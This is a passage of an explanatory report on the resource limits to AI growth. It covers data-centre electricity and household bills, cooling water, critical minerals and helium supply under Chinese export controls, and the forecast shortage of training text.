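A site can also run more computing on its existing grid connection. Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. The best large sites achieve 1.1 to 1.2, while older ones run at 1.5 to 1.7. Lowering the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 lets the same connection supply a third more computing equipment. This is hard to do in an existing building because the ratio depends heavily on the cooling design and the local climate. Replacing old chips also helps, since leading AI chips have been performing about 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year.

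### Prices and household bills

Data centres can push electricity prices up or down. A grid has large fixed costs, which customers share. Suppose these come to $1 billion a year and customers buy 10 TWh a year, so each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of fixed costs. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year adds 8.76 TWh of sales. If the grid needs no upgrades, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 5.3 cents. If serving the data centre requires upgrades that cost more than $876 million a year, it rises above 10 cents.

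For several years the first effect seems to have been at least as strong. Ostrovsky reports that a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states where electricity use grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centres, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A comparison between states cannot prove that data centres held prices down, because developers look for places where power is already cheap and plentiful. The period also ends before much of the present construction.

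Prices have since risen sharply in some regions. Wholesale electricity in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. According to the region's independent market monitor, data centres contributed up to a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points.

Attributing a price rise to data centres means estimating what the price would have been without them, and the result depends heavily on how the market works. In some regions, generators earn a fee for promising to be available in a future year, and the grid operator decides how much capacity to buy from its forecast of demand. Suppose an operator needs 100 GW and the most expensive generator it accepts bids $100 per kilowatt. Every accepted generator then receives that price, for a total of $10 billion. If a forecast of new data centres raises the need to 102 GW and the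 most expensive accepted bid rises to $150, the total becomes $15.3 billion. A 2% increase in forecast demand has then raised the cost by 53%, even if none of the new data centres has been built.

ITIF therefore blames market rules more than data centres, and some industry observers blame flawed forecasts for the recent increases. They point to Texas, where prices rose roughly in line with the national average. Texas has also added many data centres, but its pricing relies less on forecasts. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Texas differs from the other states in fuel, weather and many other ways. For households the distinction hardly matters, since bills rise whether the demand is real or only forecast.

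Wholesale electricity is only part of a household bill, which also covers the local wires. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, which at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to around $1,900 a year. If wholesale electricity made up half of the bill and the utility passed on the full 19 points, data centres would add about $180 a year. This illustrates the largest effect consistent with the monitor's estimate, and regulators can reduce it by charging data centres for the power plants and lines they require.

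### The dispute over power as a bottleneck

Many analysts see electricity as the main constraint on American AI. Goldman Sachs warned that strain on the grid could severely limit the industry's growth, according to Fortune (2025). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a severe near-term shortage. Anthropic, which itself needs a great deal of electricity, expected American AI to require at least 50 GW by 2028 and judged the country's energy system unprepared for such rapid growth. Analysts often contrast the United States with China, where Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, found on a tour of AI centres that people considered power a "solved problem". However, abundant electricity has not been enough for China to close the gap in compute, because it has far fewer advanced chips.

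Analysts at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, largely because electricity is a small share of an AI data centre's cost. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including chips, which is five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. If the equipment lasts five years, a kilowatt of capacity costs about $9,000 a year. The electricity to run it all year, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs $876. That is about 9% of the combined cost, so doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by only about 9%.

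Paying double for electricity over five years adds $4,380 per kilowatt, but leaving the equipment idle for one of those years while waiting for power wastes $9,000. A company that already owns its chips should therefore accept almost any available source of power, including expensive on-site gas, as xAI did in Memphis.

This argument is convincing for a single company but weaker for the whole industry. One company can outbid another for a turbine, but together they cannot install more turbines than factories make. High prices increase supply, including solar power and batteries, but too slowly to have powered Microsoft's idle chips in 2025.

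No public count covers everything that utilities and developers connected in 2026, but the partial evidence favours Epoch AI's position. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025, and electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 50% that year. The IEA tracked 21 very large AI sites in the United States by satellite and found that their combined capacity had tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. However, it estimated this capacity from finished floor space, and a finished hall may still lack power. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

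Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and was projected to have more than 9 GW by 2029. Six more American sites were under construction, but capacity would have to grow thirtyfold in about three years to meet that projection.

Electricity delayed particular sites and influenced where companies built, but chips did more to limit how much they built in total. The chip shortage is stronger evidence of this, because buyers probably would not have driven up memory prices and taken all of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2026 if most of them had expected to lack the power to run the chips.

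That could change once chipmakers expand. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With efficient cooling, those servers would need about 30 GW of new power each year, as much as all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. If utilities and developers connect less than that, finished servers will again have to wait for electricity.

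## Water: cooling, power generation and local supply

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Evaporating water usually removes that heat with the least electricity, so a site that is short of water needs more power.

### Counting the water

Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility's pipes. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The rest is discharge, which usually goes to a sewage works. American data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of about 12% for other users of public water systems, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). A typical data centre's withdrawal is therefore about a third higher than its consumption.

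The water that a data centre consumes in operation, on site and at power stations, is

W = E × (w + P × g)

E is the computing energy, the electricity that reaches the computers, and w is the water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of it. P is the power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total energy to computing energy. The grid's power stations consume g litres of water for each kilowatt-hour they supply. P multiplies g because the power stations also supply the electricity for cooling.

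A computing load of 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours in a year. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, it consumes 876 million litres of water on site. If P is 1.2 and g is 4, power stations consume another 4.2 billion litres, for a total of about 5.1 billion. For the same data centre on a grid where g is 10, the total would be 11.4 billion litres.

The formula leaves out the water used in chipmaking, which takes place in locations such as Taiwan, far from most data centres. Companies disclose little about this water use. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) cites Apple's estimate that its supply chain accounts for more than 99% of its water footprint. Apple also makes phones and laptops, so that share cannot be applied to AI servers.

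### Trading water for electricity

Cooling has two stages. First, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. Air cannot do this fast enough once a rack of servers draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts (Cruzes, 2026, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*), so AI data centres increasingly pump liquid past the chips. The liquid circulates in a closed loop, so hardly any is lost. In the second stage, the building releases the heat outdoors, which may evaporate water.

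The term "closed-loop cooling" can therefore mislead. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, recirculates the liquid that cools its servers, but has reserved 30 million litres of water a day, largely for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Microsoft's 2024 design for AI data centres combines a closed loop with an outdoor stage that evaporates no water. Microsoft estimates in its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* that this saves 125 million litres a year at each site.

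The litres per kilowatt-hour in the table come from Akinade and colleagues. The yearly figures cover Microsoft's own data centres and come from Priest and Solomon's *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*.

| Cooling method | When water evaporates | Litres per kWh on site | Million litres a year per Microsoft data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | all year | 2.0 to 4.0 | 750 to 1,150 |
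| Hybrid | in hot weather | 0.3 to 1.5 | 350 to 425 |
| Outside air with evaporative help | above about 29°C at Microsoft | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0 to 300 |
| Dry cooling, including closed-loop AI designs | never | about 0 | 0 |

Dry cooling needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in summer. Technology companies say evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% at summer peaks. Han and colleagues apply that figure to the whole data centre, while Akinade and colleagues apply it only to the power used for cooling, which would make the saving much smaller. The difference is also smaller over a full year. One company's mostly dry site in Nevada had a yearly power usage effectiveness 6% to 10% higher than another of its sites that relied heavily on evaporation.

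The summer figure matters most to a company that is short of power, because its grid connection has to cover demand in the hottest hour. Suppose a site has a 120-megawatt connection. If P at that hour is 1.2 with evaporative cooling and 1.5 with dry cooling, the site can run 100 megawatts of computers with water but only 80 without it.

Dry cooling also moves some water consumption to power stations. If it saves one litre per kilowatt-hour on site but raises the yearly average of P from 1.1 to 1.2, the extra electricity consumes 0.1 × g litres. The net saving is 0.6 litres on a grid where g is 4, and zero where g is 10. A town with little treated water may still benefit, because power stations mostly use water that is unfit to drink and may take it from another river basin.

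### The United Nations University study and company figures

In June 2026, the United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) put the water footprint of all data centres at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 and projected 9.3 trillion for 2030. These figures cover only the water used to supply the electricity, at a world average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, and leave out on-site cooling and chipmaking. AI accounted for about a fifth of the 2025 total, or just over 900 billion litres. Akinade and colleagues cite a lower range for AI that year, 312.5 to 765 billion litres.

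Using the world average probably makes the total too high, because nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where Aczel and colleagues found that electricity has a much smaller water footprint than average. In Brazil the footprint is nearly three times the average, largely because water evaporates from hydropower reservoirs. A reservoir loses about the same amount whether or not a data centre buys power from its dam, so an average footprint is a poor estimate of how much water one more data centre would consume.

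Company disclosures mostly cover the opposite part of the formula, the water used at the companies' own sites.

| Company | Period | Reported water use | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 41 billion litres | consumption |
| Amazon | 2025 | 9.5 billion litres | withdrawal by data centres |
| Microsoft | year to June 2025 | 13.3 billion litres withdrawn, 8.2 billion consumed | the whole company |

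Google's water consumption rose 34% in a year, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google consumed more than four times as much water as Amazon withdrew, and the gap in withdrawals is wider because Google's figure excludes the water it returned.

Amazon prefers to stress efficiency. It withdrew 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2025, against an industry average that it puts at 0.84. In Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*, an Amazon representative described total volumes as "just big numbers". Efficiency is a fair way to compare cooling designs, but a utility must supply the total volume, which can rise even as water use per kilowatt-hour falls.

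Company-wide averages also hide large differences between sites. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists 981 million litres withdrawn in Phoenix, Arizona, for 954 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about one litre per kilowatt-hour. In Boydton, Virginia, the company withdrew 362 million litres for 3,114 gigawatt-hours, about a ninth as much per kilowatt-hour. Half of Microsoft's withdrawals worldwide came from areas under water stress.

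Many technology companies also pay for replenishment, which means restoring water to rivers and aquifers through projects such as wetland restoration and leak repair. Worldwide, Microsoft replenished more water than it withdrew for the first time, but Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) notes that doing so within each watershed remains a goal. In Querétaro, Mexico, Microsoft replenished 1,119 million litres and withdrew only 19 million. In Quincy, Washington, it replenished 833 million of the 1,292 million litres it withdrew, and in Boydton it has not yet replenished any. Google replenished about 78% of the fresh water it consumed in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026).

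Using recycled water helps the local supply more directly. About three-quarters of the water Microsoft uses in Quincy is recycled or otherwise unfit for drinking, as is 99% of the water it uses in Singapore.

### Summer peaks and permits

A water utility has to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes large enough for its busiest day, which is usually a hot one. Engineers call the ratio of that day's use to average daily use the peaking factor. Han and colleagues estimate a peaking factor of 3 to 10 for data centres, and more in some cool climates. For other users it is typically 1.5 to 2.5. Microsoft requested up to 2.6 million litres a day for a site in Wisconsin but expected the site to average only about 87,000, a ratio of 30.

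A data centre that cuts its yearly water use may reduce its peak demand by much less. Suppose the 100-megawatt site consumes one litre per kilowatt-hour and has a peaking factor of 2.2, which is plausible for cooling towers. It withdraws about 3.2 million litres on an average day and 7 million on its busiest. If it switches to using water only in hot weather, it might withdraw 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour and have a peaking factor of 10. Its yearly withdrawals then fall by 91%, but its withdrawals on the busiest day fall by only 59%, to 2.9 million litres.

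Few utilities have that much to spare. The latest national survey, from 2006, found that American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people could treat, on average, 3.2 million litres a day more than their peak demand. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse now. Storage tanks can cover a few busy hours but not a month-long heatwave. The country's roughly 50,000 community water systems cannot trade water over long distances as power companies trade electricity, and developing a new source can take 20 years.

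Legal limits can restrict water use even where the pipes could carry more. Regulators issue permits that cap how much water a user may withdraw and sometimes how much it may consume, and a utility may already have promised its spare capacity to others. Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. The water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they could significantly reduce their peak use.

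### A serious threat or a minor use

UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release on a United Nations University study, says that AI is "threatening natural resources for billions". It compares AI's projected water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison conveys the size of the footprint but doesn't show that anybody would go short of water, because it assumes only about 20 litres per person per day and most of the water would evaporate on other continents.

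Technology companies compare data centres with larger users of water. Amazon calculates that Americans put over 1,300 times as much water on their lawns and gardens as its data centres withdraw worldwide. Google estimates that American data centres consume less than 1% as much water as is used on the country's lawns.

Han and colleagues project that data centres will account for 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030. Data centres' share of all water withdrawals would be smaller, because irrigation and power stations together take about 85% of the water withdrawn in the contiguous United States, leaving at most 15% for public systems. On-site use by data centres would therefore be less than 0.2% of the national total, compared with 43% for crop irrigation. Data centres would account for a larger share, 4% to 7%, of the water that users of public systems consume,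 because so much of the water data centres withdraw evaporates.

Both sides mostly argue from national or global totals, which do not show whether a particular town has enough water. Akinade and colleagues calculate that withdrawing 14 million litres a day would take 0.05% of the available drought-season flow in the Missouri River, but 104% of that in Arizona's Salt River. Across ten American sites, they found that evaporative cooling at a single facility would consume between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's peak-day capacity.

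A large river nearby does not guarantee enough treated water. The Dalles, in Oregon, lies on the Columbia River, and a data centre would take a negligible share of the river's flow even in a drought. But Google's water use in the city grew more than fourfold between 2012 and 2024, to about a third of the city's supply, and the city now wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land.

The companies are right that data centres use a small share of a country's water, and a country that wanted to save water would do better to start with irrigation. But a town that hosts a data centre has reason to worry if that one site needs most of the town's spare water capacity. Comparing the site with farms doesn't help much in that case, because much irrigation water never passes through a town's treatment plant.

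### Places where water changed a project

In December 2025, a consultancy's study cited by Han and colleagues projected that within five years water would matter more than power in choosing data centre sites. The documented cases support a weaker claim, since water has more often changed a project's cooling or timetable than stopped it. A company that cannot get water can usually switch to dry cooling if it can get the extra electricity.

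Construction of new water infrastructure may keep Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, from running at full capacity until 2031, though the site can open earlier. The campus is in a new industrial district that needs an additional 95 million litres of water a day, about a third of which is allocated to Meta. The pipes, treatment works and other upgrades will cost more than $1 billion and take about six years.

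Google had planned a data centre in Uruguay that would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. In 2023 the country's worst drought in seven decades depleted Montevideo's reserves and left its tap water unsafe to drink. After public opposition, Google redesigned the project to use air cooling. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports that Google has since also chosen air cooling in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake.

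Newton County, Georgia, is the clearest case of a refusal. A developer asked for about 23 million litres a day in 2025, more than the county had to spare, and a representative of its water authority said "we just don't have the water". Akinade and colleagues list the project as blocked. Even so, without outside funding, the upgrades needed for industrial users and future growth would raise residents' water rates by 33% over two years, compared with the usual rise of about 2% a year.

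## Minerals: metals and gases for chips, grids and robots

Most minerals in AI hardware are plentiful in the ground. Shortages arise because a few refineries, many of them in China, produce most of the usable material. A factory may have to stop if it lacks a few kilograms of it.

### What each material does

Processors are mostly silicon. Gallium compounds go into chips that convert power or handle radio signals, and into lasers that send data along optical fibre. Germanium goes into the glass of the fibre. Copper carries current through cables and transformers, and lithium stores energy in batteries. Neodymium and praseodymium, two of the 17 rare earths, make the strongest permanent magnets, which let a motor be small and powerful. Small additions of dysprosium and terbium keep those magnets working when they get hot. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers because it conducts heat well and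 does not react with anything.

Most of the production shares below come from the IEA and the US Geological Survey (USGS), including its data sheets *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026).

| Material | Main use in AI hardware | Largest suppliers | AI's share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | power chips, lasers | China, 99% of primary output | USGS figures do not separate it |
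| Germanium | optical fibre | China, about 60% | unknown, as is world output |
| Copper | cables, transformers | China, about half of smelting capacity | perhaps 3% in a fast build-out |
| Rare earths | magnets in robots' motors | China, over 90% of refining | probably tiny so far |
| Lithium | backup and robot batteries | China is the top refiner | small beside cars and grid storage |
| Helium | chip manufacture | United States 43%, Qatar 33% | below 17% of American use |

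The copper estimate assumes that each megawatt of new AI data centre takes 30 tonnes, a round number chosen for illustration. Building 30 GW a year, about the most that memory production would allow through 2027, would then take 900,000 tonnes a year. That is roughly 3% of the world's refined copper output and about an eighth of the 7 million tonnes by which the IEA expects yearly demand to grow by 2040.

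Goodin's figures give only an upper limit on AI's share of American helium use. Semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17%, and most chips have nothing to do with AI. For germanium, we can't calculate even an upper limit because, as Tolcin (2026) notes in *Germanium*, most producers do not report their output.

### Why ore is rarely the limit

The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. Producers recovered about 900 tonnes in 2025. At that rate it would last more than 1,100 years, though much of it would be uneconomic to extract. *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (USGS, 2026) found that China produced up to 98% of the world's supply of some minerals in 2023, while its shares of world reserves ranged from 20% to 52%, so its dominance does not come mainly from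 its geology.

China leads the refining of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, with an average share of around 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026).

Many minor metals are also by-products, so their supply does not follow their price in the usual way. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Even with perfect recovery, a company would have to process 20 tonnes of bauxite to get one kilogram of gallium, worth about $580 at the average US import price in 2025. The same ore yields several tonnes of aluminium, worth far more, so demand for aluminium determines how much bauxite companies process, whatever the price of gallium.

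Aluminium producers can still install equipment to recover gallium when its price is high, since most of the gallium now goes to waste. But this works only where somebody already refines the main metal, and smelters outside China are struggling. Mines normally pay smelters a fee to process their ore. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026, the lowest ever agreed in annual negotiations, partly because China had built so much smelting capacity. If smelters elsewhere close, production of their by-products will stop too.

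Copper comes closest to an ordinary shortage. A new mine can take well over a decade to go from discovery to production, and data centres compete for copper with electric vehicles and power grids. The IEA projects that mines now operating or planned will supply 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035. The previous year's projected shortfall was about 30%, before new projects advanced in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. If copper runs short, AI companies can pay more for it than most buyers. Even at $15,000 a tonne and 30 tonnes per megawatt, copper would cost $450,000, about 1% of the cost of a megawatt of AI data centre.

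### China's export restrictions

China introduced its restrictions in stages, as the United States was tightening its own controls on chips.

| Restriction | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | August 2023 | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | suspended until January 27, 2027 |
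| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | in force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, some battery materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Both suspensions began in November 2025 and were due to last a year. China extended each by only two months while it negotiated a trade deal with Washington, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Xinhua, 2026). American military users still cannot buy the restricted materials, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026). Each export of the seven rare earths in the April 2025 rules still needs a licence, according to *China's Rare-Earth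 Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026).

The restrictions raised prices sharply. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). By spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025.

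American industry nevertheless kept using gallium, consuming 19,700 kilograms in 2022, 17,800 in 2023 and about 19,000 in 2025, when the ban applied until November. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage because American buyers turned to Japan, Germany and Canada and made more of their own gallium-based wafers.

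The evidence that gallium from China still reached the United States despite China's export ban is stronger than the evidence that the United States can do without it. The United States imported about 25,000 kilograms of gallium metal in 2025, but all countries outside China combined produced only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium. Most of the imports must therefore have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or gallium that China had exported to other countries. The ban might have hurt the United States far more if China had been able to stop buyers in those countries from reselling its gallium.

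After rare-earth exports began to require licences in April 2025, some carmakers outside China ran their factories below capacity or closed them temporarily because they could not get magnets. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, which carmakers would gladly have paid. But they could not finish a car without the magnets for its motors, and exporters could not ship those without a licence. The IEA estimates that the suspended October 2025 rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the goods that depend on these materials, so the actual loss would probably be much smaller.

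### The helium shortage of 2026

The war in Iran tested supply more severely than any export rule. After fighting began on February 28, 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off most of the helium from Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). In March, DW warned in *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) that the shortage could slow chip production worldwide.

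Hutcheson (2026) found in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* that the disruption to helium supplies had no measurable effect on chip sales or production in the first ten weeks. Chipmakers held stocks and had other suppliers, and TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. A factory that raises its recovery rate from 80% to 90% halves the amount it has to buy. Chipmakers can also easily outbid other users of helium, as Oxford Economics pointed out in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026).

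Helium supplies stayed tight through the year. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned its own on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East squeeze*, 2026). By then the United States had become the top source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

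In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One of three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had restricted its allocations.

The closure of the strait also disrupted the supply of sulphur, which refiners turn into the acid they use to process copper, lithium and rare earths. China curbed its exports of sulphuric acid in May, and at some refineries acid became the largest cost, ahead of energy.

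### Stockpiles, recycling, substitutes and new refineries

A stockpile gives the quickest protection. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries other than the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. A year's supply of gallium for the United States would cost only about $11 million at 2025 import prices, though a sudden large order would raise the price. Getting permission is harder than paying, because China's licensing rules require a committed end use for each export, which makes it difficult to build stocks abroad. The United States has moved away from stockpiling helium and finished selling its federal reserve in 2024. In October 2026 it added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers more access to federal finance, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St.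 John, 2026).

Recycling will take longer. The IEA expects the average recycling rate for major energy minerals to rise from around 10% to nearly 20% by 2040. American companies already recover gallium from factory offcuts but none from discarded devices, each of which contains very little.

Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phone amplifiers, and other semiconductors can replace it in some lasers, but high-performance optical fibre has few alternatives to germanium. Manufacturers must also redesign and test a product before switching to a substitute.

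Building new refineries will take until the 2030s. Planned and existing mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. Refineries there could process less than 40,000 tonnes, and factories could turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. Refineries outside the dominant refining country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

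New gallium producers also face the risk that Chinese plants, which used only a little over half of their capacity in 2025, will raise output and undercut them before they have repaid their loans. A guaranteed minimum price would reduce that risk. The United States last produced primary gallium in 1987. In November 2025 the government awarded $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana, which is far from a commercial supply.

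### A chip-heavy future and a robot-heavy one

If AI remains mostly software in data centres, its growth will require large amounts of copper and small amounts of gallium, germanium and helium. If it moves into robots, it will also require magnets, which are harder to obtain outside China.

Suppose a humanoid robot contains 3 kilograms of magnets, though the true amount depends on how many motors it has and how strong they are. Rare earths make up about 30% of a magnet's weight, or 0.9 kilograms per robot. Ten million robots a year would then need 9,000 tonnes of rare earths, half of what magnet and alloy makers outside China may be able to process in 2035. Carmakers, wind turbine makers and armed forces will want the same supply. According to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026), the American government planned to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet material for its stockpile in the 2025 fiscal year.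 At 3 kilograms per robot, 450 tonnes would be enough for 150,000 robots.

Designers can build motors without rare earths, but such motors are usually heavier for the same force. The extra weight matters more in a robot's arm than in a factory fan, because the robot has to lift its own motors.

Lithium is less of a worry. If a robot carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and an electric car a 60-kilowatt-hour one, 30 robots need as much lithium as one car. The ten million robots would need about as much as 330,000 cars.

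### Effects on AI so far

Little evidence suggests that a lack of minerals has slowed AI. The chip shortage of 2026 came from full wafer lines and too few memory factories. Helium did raise some costs. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected supply problems to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. AI developers would hardly notice a chip price increase of that size.

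A longer helium shortage would probably hurt other industries before AI. In *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, S&P Global sees less risk of a shutdown than of chipmakers gradually shifting scarce capacity to their most profitable products. These include AI chips, so makers of cars and household appliances would be more likely to run short of chips.

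A sudden interruption of supply is the greater risk, and buyers would have little time to prepare. At the end of 2025, American users held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium, enough for roughly two months.

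## Data: text, feedback, practice tasks and robot experience

Language models learn in two main stages, which use different data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, and picks up language, facts and some reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Developers count text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, which average about 0.8 words each in English.

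| Kind of data | What it mainly teaches | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | language, facts, general reasoning | how much people have written |
| Licensed and private text | specialist and recent knowledge | owners' consent, privacy |
| Human judgements of answers | helpfulness, tone, when to refuse | the judges' time |
| Tasks with automatic checks | mathematics, programming, using software | the work of writing tasks and checks |
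| Records of agents at work | long jobs, using tools, recovering from mistakes | how much people use agents and let developers record them |
| Robot and driving experience | movement, handling objects | the number of machines in use |

### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), is the best-known forecast of a data shortage. In the first version, they predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, according to Fortune (2024), but they revised the forecast in 2024.

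The revised version estimates that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on it several times. With both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

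The largest training sets typically held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The published forecast for reaching that size has a median of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032, or about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text.

Other sources of text would not delay the shortage by much. Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using all of them would delay it by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could add 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

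Elon Musk claimed that AI had exhausted all human training data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever spoke of "peak data", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*.

OpenAI's own measurements, however, show that its pretrained models have kept getting better at predicting a fixed set of the company's code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this improvement has been about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same data as evidence that pretraining still works.

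This evidence counts against Musk and Sutskever more than against Villalobos and colleagues. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find ways round a shortage, and their median date is still two years away. The measurements also cover only code, which developers can generate and check more easily than most text, and do not show how much human text each model used.

### Getting more out of the same text

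The cheapest response to a shortage of new text is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on new text, but the gains from further passes fell quickly.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much models could gain from better training methods when text is limited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text, about 50,000 times less than the largest training sets of 2024. With standard settings, the models eventually overfitted, meaning they fitted the training text so closely that they predicted new text worse. The largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

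The researchers fixed this by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual level. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models helped even more. Together, three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the full combination of methods. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but much of the gain can be achieved in practice. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

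Repeating text can also ease a shortage of data but make training take longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters benefited from 20 passes instead of 8 if it processed the text in smaller batches, and from 32 with further adjustments. But smaller batches require more sequential steps, so adding chips speeds up training less. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result.

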